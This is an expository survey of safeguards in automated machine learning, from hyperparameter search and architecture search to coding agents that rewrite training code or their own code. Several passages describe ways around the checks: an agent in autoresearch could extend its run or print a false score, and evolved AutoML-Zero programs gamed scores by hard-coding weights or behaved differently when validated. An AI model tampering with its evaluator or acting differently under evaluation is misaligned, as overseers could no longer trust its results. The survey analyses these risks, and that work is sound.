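# Safeguards for automated code and architecture changes in machine learning

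## What changes itself, and what counts as a safeguard

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses a machine learning system's models, settings or training procedures by search instead of by hand. The field began with fairly modest choices, such as how fast a neural network should learn or how many layers it should have. Language models that can write and run programs have since greatly widened the range. Agents built on them now rewrite training code and, in some projects, their own code. Every such system needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and the methods in use differ greatly in what they guarantee.

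### Training, validation and test data

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a collection of examples. It does not adjust the hyperparameters, or settings, which a person or a program must choose beforehand. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. Training is slow if the rate is too small and overshoots good parameter values if it is too large.

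Suppose a company wants a spam filter and has 10,000 correctly labeled emails. It trains on 7,000 of them and uses another 1,500, the validation set, to compare settings. Learning rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 produce filters that label 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.3% of the validation emails correctly, so the company picks 0.01. The last 1,500 emails are the test set, which the company didn't use for training or for choosing the learning rate. It scores the chosen filter on them once and gets 94.7%.

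A drop like that is normal. At about 95% accuracy, chance alone typically moves a score on 1,500 emails by around 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the three learning rates. Scoring all three filters on the same emails cancels only some of this noise. The highest of several noisy scores quite likely benefited from luck, which doesn't carry over to a fresh set of emails.

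If the company had compared its learning rates on the test set, it would have had no clean measurement left. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes this as knowledge of the test set leaking into the model. Careful splitting only delays the problem. *Datasets*, a page in Google's machine learning course, explains that validation and test sets both "wear out". The more decisions people base on the same data, the less confidence they can have in the model's predictions on new data. A program that tries thousands of candidates can wear out a validation set faster than a person who tries three. The split can also be faulty. Google gives the example of a spam filter with 99% precision on both training and test data, where many of the test emails are duplicates of training emails.

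### Propose, score, accept or reject

Most systems that automatically change machine learning code or architectures share the same loop. A proposer generates a candidate, a changed version that nobody has adopted yet. An evaluator, consisting of the scoring code and its data, scores the candidate. An acceptance rule then compares the candidate with the incumbent, the version currently in use, and either adopts the candidate or discards it. The next round starts from whichever version was kept. The simplest acceptance rule, called greedy, adopts any candidate whose measured score beats the incumbent's.

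*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop with these same parts and calls the acceptance rule a gate. It notes that practical systems mostly adopt changes by rules of thumb, such as a rolling average of recent scores or the best result from several runs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a diagnosis step, in which the system works out what is going wrong before it proposes a change. This step is useful for an agent that can read its own failure logs, but not for a random search over learning rates.

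Each round builds on the last, so a mistake in one round affects later ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites another's code. The incumbent is always the best-scoring agent so far. If a worse agent replaces it through a lucky score, the system has made a false acceptance, meaning it has adopted a change that does not improve true performance. Later rewrites then start from the worse agent, and better candidates have to beat its lucky score. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search.

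Some self-changing procedures have no accept-or-reject step. Adaptive optimisation covers procedures that alter their own update rule or settings while they run. For example, a training program might halve its learning rate whenever the validation score has stopped rising for five passes through the data. The program applies the change immediately, without training a second copy at the old rate to see whether the change helped. Any assurance must come from studying the halving rule in advance or from a guard that runs alongside it.

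### Four levels of change

How much can go wrong depends on what the system may touch.

| What may change | Example | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data | Architecture, training code, search method |
| Network architecture | Number and type of layers, connections between them | The list of permitted building blocks, search method |
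| Training code | A new training objective, a new way of preparing data | Search method, evaluator |
| The improving system itself | An agent's prompts, tools, memory or search strategy | Often the evaluator and the acceptance rule |

AutoML traditionally deals with settings and architectures. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) defines the field as automating the choice of a pipeline's elements through search, and lists methods ranging from trying every combination on a grid to evolutionary algorithms. In all of them, a human first specifies the options. *AutoSOTA* (2026) calls this a closed-world assumption and considers it a weakness, because a search over a fixed set of network components cannot invent a new kind of component or debug the surrounding software. The AutoSOTA system instead allows edits to a research project's entire source code.

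Limiting a search to a fixed set of options is a weakness, but it is also a kind of safeguard that is easy to overlook. When a search can only pick a learning rate between 0.001 and 0.1, the worst likely outcome is a badly trained model. If the search can edit code, the edited code could also delete a check or read the answers to the test.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, define the boundary formally. In ordinary optimisation, the design space D stays the same between rounds (D<sub>t+1</sub> = D<sub>t</sub>), and only the chosen point x<sub>t</sub> inside it changes. In what they call recursive self-design, the system S<sub>t</sub> that does the searching and acting also changes in response to feedback, within limits that humans set. They would regard a new retry count as weak evidence of self-design and a new file-editing tool as stronger evidence, because the tool changes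 how the agent approaches every later task. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own repository to change its tools and workflow, while the outer procedure for exploring new versions stays as its designers wrote it.

### What "recursive" adds

In recursive self-improvement, an improved system makes its own next improvement, so gains can compound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky later applied the term to a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks.

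Most AutoML improves a product without changing the improver. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. After a week of automated search, a company's spam filter may be much better, but the search program is unchanged and will be no better at tuning the next filter. Pu and colleagues likewise classify AutoML as using a fixed search rule to revise the choices that govern how a model learns. The same limitation is common beyond AutoML. In almost all recent self-improving systems, "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop", according to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

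Pu and colleagues make the distinction concrete with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches:

- The agent can add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. This changes how it does its tasks.
- It can change the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, so that more of them show missed tests put right. This changes how later versions learn.
- It can replace the procedure that comes up with such selection rules, say by searching over several candidate rules where it used to make a single adjustment based on failure counts. This changes how it will improve from then on.

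Only the change to the procedure is recursive in their strict sense. In all three cases the task objective, the acceptance criteria and the budget stay fixed, so a system can be recursive without being able to change the rule used to judge it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter definition still, reserving "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds, "We are not there yet". Because definitions vary so much, it helps to ask what a given experiment compared. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates three questions: whether the system acts better, whether a new training procedure trains systems better, and whether the improved improver can improve itself. It requires matched starting points and budgets for each comparison.

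There is still little evidence on whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. In eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites of an agent and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. The same human-built agent proposed all the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then had one of the improved agents propose rewrites and compared it with the human-built one. Each ran three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one, a result the researchers call inconclusive.

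Liu and colleagues report that, from the same starting system and with matched budgets, Tan and colleagues' revised improver gained 7.2 points in the next round, compared with 4.9 for the original. Over five rounds, the revised improver gained 26.2 points and the original gained 20.7. This is decent evidence that the revised improver is better in one setting, but it is not evidence of acceleration, because the gain per round shrank with both improvers and the resources used to revise the improver are counted separately.

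Pu and colleagues point out that changes to the improvement mechanism can invalidate previous verification results. A check that caught the old proposer's typical errors may miss the new one's.

### Tested, certified, proved

Three grades of assurance recur in this subject. A change is *tested* if it passed some checks. It is *statistically certified* if there is evidence that it improves a stated objective, with a bounded probability of error under a stated model of how the data arise. It is *formally proved* if a derivation, usually checked by a computer, shows that the changed program meets a written specification. The company's move from a learning rate of 0.1 to 0.01 can illustrate all three.

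The change is **tested** when the company trains one filter at each rate. The company adopts the change because the new filter scores 95.3% on the validation set, against 94.8% for the old one, and the training program still runs without errors. This test takes little work and catches gross failures, but nobody can say how likely it is that the half-point gain was luck.

**Statistically certified.** Training involves chance because random numbers set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. So the company trains many pairs of filters, one at each rate. The two filters in a pair share a random seed, and each pair uses a new one. Suppose the difference within a pair can never exceed two points in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then gives the average gain required to adopt the new rate with at most a 5% risk of accepting a change that does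 not help. If the average gain is half a point, the company needs 96 pairs, or 192 training runs. The certificate covers only the average over random seeds on those 1,500 validation emails. A claim about next month's mail would need fresh emails and an assumption that next month's spam resembles this month's.

A limit on the learning rate can be **formally proved**. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and a training error of 15w². The slope of the error is 30w, and each training step subtracts the learning rate times the slope from w. At a rate of 0.1, a step takes w to w − 3w = −2w, so the distance from the best value, zero, doubles every step and training diverges. At 0.01, a step takes w to 0.7w, which is closer to zero. Both results hold for every starting value, with no sampling and no error probability. More generally, if the slope of the error never changes faster than some constant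 L, every learning rate below 2/L lowers the error at each full step until the slope reaches zero. In this example L is 30, so the limit is about 0.067.

The proof concerns training error, so it does not show that the filter will catch more spam, and a useful value of L is usually unknown for a real neural network. The three grades therefore have no simple ranking, because the value of an assurance also depends on what it claims. A certificate about accuracy on real mail may well be more useful to the company than a proof about training error.

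A change can score higher in testing and still fail certification. Wu and colleagues tried small changes to the learning rate and two related settings on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Over five rounds, with six paired runs each, the candidates reached between 56.19% and 56.31% accuracy, against 56.05% for the incumbent. A greedy rule would have accepted gains like these. The statistical gate rejected all of the candidates because the lower end of the plausible range for the gain was below zero. The changes may still have been real improvements, but six runs were too few to tell.

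Formal proof seems further off for changes of this kind. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, but Wu and colleagues consider such proofs unattainable in noisy, large-scale machine learning.

Early signs suggest that testing is the grade that covers the changes systems adopt today. AIDE² accepted its seven rewrites because their average scores on hidden data were higher, but it did not bound the chance that a given acceptance was false. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, and an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In a retrospective analysis of incidents on its claude.ai service, Anthropic found that such a review of every change would have stopped about one in three of the bugs responsible. This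 review is useful, but it does not give an error probability for the next change or prove that the code meets a specification.

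## How tuning and architecture search make changes inside a fixed search space

Most established AutoML methods choose among options that a person wrote down in advance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give a standard definition. The search space Λ has one dimension for each setting, and each dimension is a bounded range or a list. After t trials, the incumbent is the setting with the lowest estimated error so far:

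λ<sub>t</sub><sup>∗</sup> = argmin Err(λ), over λ in {λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>t</sub>}

Here Err(λ) is the error measured on validation data. The formula describes greedy acceptance and does not correct for noise or the number of trials. In about 10% of the cases that Schneider and colleagues re-analysed, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

### Stopping weak settings early

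The simplest search draws settings at random, trains a model with each and keeps the best. This wastes a lot of computing time, because many poor settings look poor after a few passes through the data. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, proposed a method that stops those runs early. The user gives a minimum and maximum for every setting, the most training any one model may receive, and the factor by which to thin the field at each stage. With a maximum of 81 passes and a factor of three, the first round goes like this:

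1. Draw 81 random settings and train a model with each for one pass.
2. Keep the 27 with the lowest validation loss (a measure of error) and train them for three passes.
3. Keep nine and train them for nine passes, then keep three and train them for 27.
4. Train the last one for 81 passes.

Each stage takes 81 passes, so the round takes 405 even if every model restarts from scratch at each stage. Training all 81 models in full would take 6,561.

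A setting that learns slowly but ends well can be dropped at the first stage. To rank two settings reliably, the search has to wait until each model's loss is within half the gap between their final losses of its own final value. Nobody knows in advance how long that takes, so Hyperband runs further rounds that start with 27, 9, 6 and 5 settings and give each a longer first stage. The five settings in the last round all train for the full 81 passes. Hyperband then returns the setting with the lowest validation loss seen at any point.

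Li, Jamieson and colleagues found that Hyperband, a method for tuning hyperparameters, was five to 30 times faster than popular alternatives on a range of problems. They also proved guarantees about how much computing the search needs to reach a low validation loss. These guarantees don't bound the chance that the chosen configuration does worse on new data than the one it would replace.

Hyperband draws settings at random, regardless of the results of earlier trials. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) replaces most of these random draws with proposals based on past trials. It fits two probability densities to those trials, l(x) for settings that did well and g(x) for settings that did badly, and proposes the candidate with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). If learning rates near 0.01 keep producing good spam filters and rates near 0.1 keep producing bad ones, the next proposal will probably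 be near 0.01.

BOHB picks a fixed share of its configurations at random, in case its model of past trials is misleading. With five rounds and a third of the configurations picked at random, BOHB would at worst be 15 times slower than plain random search, but it would still eventually find equally good configurations. Like Hyperband, it selects the configuration with the best validation score.

Tuning and architecture search can change only the settings listed in the search space. The training program, the evaluator and the search procedure stay as people wrote them, and the version in use doesn't change until the search is over.

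### Changing settings during a run

Population based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, adopts changes while the models are still learning. It trains a group of models in parallel, each with its own settings. At regular checks, a model that is doing badly copies the weights (the trained parameters) and settings of one that is doing well, perturbs the copied settings, and continues training. In one version, models in the bottom 20% copy from the top 20% and multiply each setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random.

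Suppose the spam-filter company trains five filters this way and lets the method adjust only the learning rate. The top 20% is then one filter, and so is the bottom 20%.

| Filter | Rate | Accuracy at first check | Action | New rate | Accuracy at second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 95.0% | Continues | 0.010 | 95.2% |
| B | 0.020 | 94.8% | Continues | 0.020 | 94.9% |
| C | 0.030 | 94.5% | Continues | 0.030 | 94.7% |
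| D | 0.050 | 93.6% | Continues | 0.050 | 93.9% |
| E | 0.100 | 91.2% | Copies A, multiplies rate by 1.2 | 0.012 | 95.3% |

At the second check, E is the best and D is the worst, so D copies E. If D draws the factor 0.8, it continues at a rate of 0.0096.

E began using the rate of 0.012 before anyone had tested it. Right after the copy, E has A's weights and therefore A's accuracy, whatever its new rate, so the second check gives the first evidence of the rate's effect. E leads A there by 0.1 points, which is well within the noise on 1,500 emails but still enough for D to inherit from E. If the perturbation had been bad, E would probably have fallen back to the bottom and copied a better filter again. This is a crude form of rollback, and it limits the damage to some wasted training as long as the scores are roughly right.

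Jaderberg and colleagues call the method "inherently greedy" and found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results. They also tried a stricter rule, under which a model copies another only if the other's last ten scores have a higher average and the difference passes Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. With this rule, a translation system scored 0.52 BLEU points higher than a heavily hand-tuned baseline on the validation set and 0.35 points higher on the test set. BLEU measures overlap with human translations.

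Wu and colleagues count Hyperband, BOHB and population based training among the systems that adopt changes by rules of thumb. The t-test rule is a partial exception. A run performs many of these tests without correcting for their number, so passing them doesn't certify the run as a whole.

In another experiment, on image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues selected models with one scoring network and reported results with a different one, to avoid optimising the reported score directly. This precaution takes little effort and doesn't depend on the search method.

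The range of a setting is less fixed here than in Hyperband. Thirteen increases in a row multiply a learning rate by more than ten, which can take it outside its starting range unless the programmer adds a limit. People still fix the list of adjustable settings, the training code and the score. Li, Dalibard and colleagues later built a general service at DeepMind and Google that does not depend on a particular architecture or training procedure, and used it to train WaveNet, a speech synthesis model (*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, 2019).

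### What current tools do by default

These tuning methods date from 2016 to 2018, and some current tools search less than they do. AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML library created at Amazon, predicts one column of a table from the others. Hyperparameter search is off by default, according to *TabularPredictor.fit*, the manual page for its main training command. AutoGluon instead trains a fixed list of models with preset settings, including neural networks and several kinds of decision-tree ensemble. It scores each model on a random held-out part of the training data and combines models into a weighted average.

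The developers have in effect done much of the search beforehand. One of the higher-quality presets uses a portfolio of about 100 models, chosen through simulations on 200 other datasets. AutoGluon's 2026 release notes, *Version 1.6.0*, describe a new top preset with a portfolio of seven configurations, led by models pretrained on tabular data. The new preset beat the previous version's top preset in 67% of comparisons and trained 27 times faster. A shorter portfolio also reduces the chance that a model scores best by luck, since fewer candidates are compared on the user's validation data.

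After selecting a model, a tool may retrain it on all the data, including the part it had set aside. The extra data often helps, but then no data is left to check the retrained model, so it goes into use based on the original model's score. AutoGluon's default preset doesn't retrain, while its "good" and "high" quality presets do, and then use the retrained model for predictions. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, leaves retraining off by default in its hosted version of AutoGluon. The AutoML company Kumo also leaves it off by default, but its *refit_full* option adds even the test data to the training set.

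The default random split can also give misleading scores when data changes over time, as spam does. A filter might train on March's emails and then be scored on February's. AutoGluon 1.6 added an option that makes every internal split respect time order or keep related rows together, but the user has to declare the structure. The manual warns that validation data supplied by the user "should not be considered a fully unseen dataset" afterwards, and tells users to keep a separate test set.

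### Searching over architectures

An architecture search chooses layers and connections, which gives it far more options than tuning a few numerical settings. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of image classifiers. For each layer, the controller picks a filter height and a filter width from {1, 3, 5, 7} and a number of filters from {24, 36, 48, 64}. These choices give 64 combinations per layer, or about 69 billion for six layers, before counting the ways to connect the layers.

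A fixed program builds each described network and trains it on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. The program also repairs faulty designs, for instance by feeding the image to any layer with no input and padding layers of mismatched size. The controller's reward, R, is the cube of the network's accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The controller's parameters, θ, are updated to maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R]. Each update makes choices that led to above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

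The controller improves during the search as a fixed rule updates it after every batch of scores, with no accept-or-reject step. Zoph and Le chose the classifier only at the end. They took the architecture with the best validation score out of 12,800, tuned a few of its settings and measured its test error once, at 3.65%. The search needed a great deal of computing power, which the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) puts at 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks.

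Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with random mutation. People fixed the outer structure of the network, and the search designed two small modules that repeat inside it, using a list of eight operations. The method keeps a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the architecture of the most accurate one, and usually changes one operation or connection. It trains the resulting child, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member. (Some other methods use edits that leave the network's output unchanged, so that the child can keep its parent's weights.)

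The child joins the population even if it scores worse than its parent, so the search has no acceptance test in the usual sense. A network with a lucky score can produce children for only 100 cycles before it becomes the oldest and is removed. The algorithm trains and scores each child separately, which makes it harder for one lucky result to dominate. A lucky score can still affect the final choice, because the algorithm returns the most accurate network it has ever recorded, including those it removed long ago. In the experiments, each search covered 20,000 networks and took about a week on 450 GPUs. The researchers then retrained the best 20 from each search at a larger size.

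### Sharing weights between architectures

Most of that computation goes into training every candidate separately. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) also turns the choice between operations into a set of adjustable numbers.

At each connection, DARTS runs all the permitted operations and mixes their outputs. Each operation has a score α, and its share of the mix is e<sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>α</sup> over all the operations. If a convolution, a pooling operation and a plain copy have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The search then has two nested objectives:

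min<sub>α</sub> L<sub>val</sub>(w<sup>∗</sup>(α), α)

subject to w<sup>∗</sup>(α) = argmin<sub>w</sub> L<sub>train</sub>(w, α)

The inner line gives the weights w that minimise the training loss for a given architecture α. The outer line gives the architecture whose trained weights have the lowest validation loss. As *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains, DARTS alternates between adjusting the weights on training data and adjusting the architecture on validation data. The validation set thus becomes a second training set, so a low loss on it is weaker evidence that the model will perform well on new images.

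Fully training the weights w before every change to α would take far too long, so DARTS approximates the trained weights with a single training step. A toy problem from Liu, Simonyan and Yang shows how this affects the search. Let the training loss be (w − α)² and the validation loss αw − 2α + 1. Full training sets w = α, which turns the validation loss into (α − 1)², so the best choice is α = 1. If the search treats w as fixed, the slope of the validation loss with respect to α is w − 2, and the search settles at α = w = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. In this example, a single step of size 0.5 trains w fully, so the search finds α = 1. With a step of 0.1, it settles at about 1.67. One step is rarely enough to train a real network, and Liu, Simonyan and Yang knew of no guarantee that their procedure converges.

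When the search ends, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and deletes the rest, so the final network differs from the mixture that the search optimised. To account for this, Liu, Simonyan and Yang ran the search four times, trained the four resulting designs briefly from scratch and chose the best using validation data, not the test set. They then discarded all the weights and trained the chosen design from scratch. Its test error was 2.76%. The search took a few GPU days, while comparable searches had taken 2,000 GPU days with reinforcement learning and 3,150 with evolution.

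### Evolving the learning algorithm itself

Human-designed building blocks make a search easier but also determine much of its result. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that typical search spaces are so full of good solutions that advanced methods often beat random search only slightly. They tried to remove most of the human design by evolving the whole learning algorithm from 65 basic mathematical operations, whereas research on learned optimisers replaces only the rule that updates the weights.

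Each candidate is a program with three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn, which share a small memory. People wrote the loop that runs them:

1. Setup prepares the memory.
2. For each training example, the loop puts the input into memory and runs Predict. Only then does it add the correct label and run Learn.
3. For each validation example, the loop supplies the input and runs Predict alone. It compares the prediction with the label outside the program's memory.

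A candidate can't read the validation labels because they are never in its memory. It can't change the loop either, since none of the 65 operations can access anything outside that memory.

The search starts from empty programs and inserts, removes or alters instructions at random. As in regularised evolution, new programs replace the oldest ones. Acceptable programs are so rare that, even for simple linear regression, random search found only one in ten million. The researchers searched on 36 image-classification tasks, used nine others to choose among the resulting programs, and kept the CIFAR-10 test set for the final evaluation. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on that test set, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

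The fixed loop didn't stop programs from scoring well in unintended ways. In one experiment, the search used a single task whose labels came from a "teacher" network. Evolution produced a program with the teacher's weights written in as constants, so it predicted well without learning anything. Using 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, fixed this without any new restriction on the programs. Constants no longer worked, and evolution arrived at backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

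The best image-classification program also behaved differently in training and validation. Each run of Predict ended by replacing the current weights with the sum of all earlier ones, and each run of Learn began by undoing this. The two functions alternate during training, so the swap had no effect there, but Learn never runs during validation, so the summed weights stayed in place. This was harmless and useful, much like the common practice of averaging weights over a training run. But it shows that a program's behavior can come to depend on whether it is being validated, even without an explicit signal, which would be worrying in a system where the difference brought a larger advantage.

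### The search space as a safeguard

In all these methods, the fixed search space acts as a safeguard. Each candidate is only a number, a list of layers or a short sequence of arithmetic instructions, and a fixed program turns it into a model and scores it. A bad choice therefore gives a poor model but cannot alter the evaluator.

This assurance covers every candidate in the space, including those nobody has tried, so in that respect it is stronger than any number of tests. It assumes that the fixed program treats candidates purely as data, with no bug that lets a strange value do something else, and that none of the options change the evaluation. For example, if the company made the random seed of its data split a tunable setting, the search would favour whichever seed put the easiest emails in the validation set.

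Even when both assumptions hold, the safeguard does not protect against a lucky score or a badly chosen objective. A filter tuned for overall accuracy may still block the few emails that matter most. A permitted setting may also take too much memory or time to run. In one set of Hyperband experiments, Li, Jamieson and colleagues had to add a three-gigabyte memory limit and a six-minute time limit for each configuration.

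The safeguard is also easiest to check in the smallest spaces. A person can try both ends of a learning-rate range before the search begins. Nobody can inspect 69 billion architectures, but all of them are image classifiers built from familiar parts. In AutoML-Zero's space, people can still say what no program can do, but working out what a particular program does takes effort. Real, Liang and colleagues had to simplify the evolved code and remove pieces one at a time to see which mattered. They also found expressions that happened to produce a good learning rate on the search tasks but would not have done so elsewhere, and replaced them by hand.

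A candidate written in a general programming language can open files, import libraries and redefine functions, so the search space no longer protects the evaluator. Protection has to come from limits on what the running program can access.

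## How language-model agents rewrite training code and their own tools

A language model can propose changes that nobody listed beforehand. Given the spam-filter company's training program and its past scores, a model might write code to include the sender's address, which the program had ignored. One edit can also change the architecture, the optimiser and the data handling together, so when the score rises it may be unclear which part helped.

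Code edits are harder to judge than changes to a learning rate. Some edited versions crash, so the loop has to handle crashes. If the scoring code sits in the same folder as the code being edited, only an instruction or a technical barrier protects it from the agent's edits.

### Autoresearch edits one training file

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a working program for training a small language model and lets the agent experiment overnight. The agent edits train.py, which contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop, but may not edit prepare.py, which contains the evaluator. A person edits program.md, which holds the agent's instructions.

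Karpathy, in *AutoResearch Explorer*, sets out the steps of an experiment:

1. The agent reads the code and picks something to try, such as a new architecture or a different optimiser setting.
2. It edits train.py.
3. Training runs for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and the evaluator measures validation bits per byte.
4. If the figure fell, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If not, the agent goes back to the previous version.

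The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. It saves its edits in Git, a version-control system, according to the launch post quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. A person can therefore read the edits afterwards.

Bits per byte is the number of bits the language model needs, on average, to encode one byte of the validation text. The better a model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the usual training loss is an average per token, which tends to rise when the chunks are longer. Converting to bytes removes this effect:

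bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A loss of 2.8 with four-byte tokens and a loss of 3.5 with five-byte tokens both come to about 1.01 bits per byte, so models with different vocabularies can be compared directly.

The time limit has a similar purpose. A bigger network gets the same five minutes as a smaller one, so it has to make up for processing less text. However, the limit favours changes that improve results quickly on one particular GPU, while models that people use train for far longer.

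Autoresearch accepts changes greedily, comparing a single run of each candidate with the best earlier result. It doesn't repeat runs to measure how much of the difference is luck. All of a night's comparisons also use the same validation text, which can favor edits that happen to suit it. Karpathy's follow-up post in March 2026 is therefore more informative than the overnight scores. He reported that two days of autoresearch on nanochat, a related project for training small chat models, produced about 20 retained changes. The changes carried over to a model twice as deep, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, by about 11%. This doesn't show that any particular change helps, but luck on the validation text is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

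Only an instruction protects the evaluator. The file train.py contains the network as well as the lines that stop training at the time limit and call the evaluator, so an agent could lengthen its own run or print a different score without touching prepare.py. People control the instructions, the data and the metric, but that control depends on the agent's cooperation and on someone reading the edits.

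Autoresearch produced a better training script after two days, but the agent and the language model behind it did not change.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's deployment checks

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, also edits programs to raise a score, but it keeps an archive of many programs instead of a single incumbent. The user marks the blocks of code that the agent may change and supplies a scoring function. In each cycle, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, a controller program draws a parent and a few other programs for inspiration from the archive and puts them into a prompt with their scores. One of Google's Gemini models writes an edit. The controller applies the edit, scores the new program and stores it.

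AlphaEvolve's controller runs the evaluator and records the score, so the system doesn't rely on the language model to report its own results. The archive aims for a mix of strong and varied programs, so a new program can be useful without beating the best one. The system runs easy tests first, and only promising candidates go on to harder ones. This saves a lot of work when scoring one program takes around 100 hours of computing.

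Novikov and colleagues report four applications inside Google. In each, a program must pass checks suited to that application, as well as score highly, before it enters the company's systems.

| Application | What AlphaEvolve could change | Checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | A function that ranks suitable machines | Simulation on recent workloads from outside the search, then measurement after release | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
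| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini | The rule for cutting matrices into tiles | Tests on half of the collected matrix shapes, which the search did not use | 23% faster on average, with 1% less training time for Gemini |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU | The circuit description | Verification that the circuit still works the same way, and validation by chip designers | A simpler circuit, which Google integrated into an upcoming chip |
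| Attention, a core operation in language models | Code produced by a compiler | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then expert confirmation for all possible inputs | 32% faster, with no deployment reported |

The data-centre function is short enough to work through by hand. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take up, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

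−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler favours machines with high scores. Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine. That machine scores −3. On another, the job would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, for a score of −5.8. The function prefers the balanced fit, which makes it less likely that a machine runs out of one resource while plenty of the other sits idle. Google also considered deep reinforcement learning for this problem, but preferred code that engineers could read and debug.

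The scheduler checks that every machine on the list can take the job before the function runs, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. The tiling rule is similarly limited because it changes how the computer splits up a multiplication, not the arithmetic itself. Both cases again use a fixed search space as a safeguard, this time around a small piece of free-form code. This is probably the most useful idea in these deployments, provided that the new code does nothing except return a ranking or a tile size.

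The circuit and the attention code had no such limit, so Google had to check each change in full. None of the checks in the table gives a bound on the probability of error. Expert confirmation that a change is correct for all possible inputs is the closest to a formal proof, although Novikov and colleagues do not describe a computer-checked proof.

The scheduling function had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind published its launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs and credits it with a 20% cut in the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage. The follow-up does not describe the checks behind these gains. In the applications that Novikov and colleagues describe, people chose the problem, supplied the scoring function and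 decided what to release.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own repository, uses test scores where the Gödel machine requires proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the proof requirement impractical.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent made up of a language model, a command line, and a tool that could view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents. The parent read the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed one new feature, and wrote it into its code to produce a child. An evaluator then tested the child on programming tasks.

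A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. When the system later chooses parents, an agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero. The entry test is deliberately weak. Along the line that led to the best agent, the score twice dropped below the parent's, and a rule that rejected lower-scoring children would have discarded those versions. Since the archive also keeps the better-scoring agents, a bad child does little harm beyond the computing time it uses.

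On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was nearly a third smaller, as one might expect after picking the best of many agents on so few tasks.

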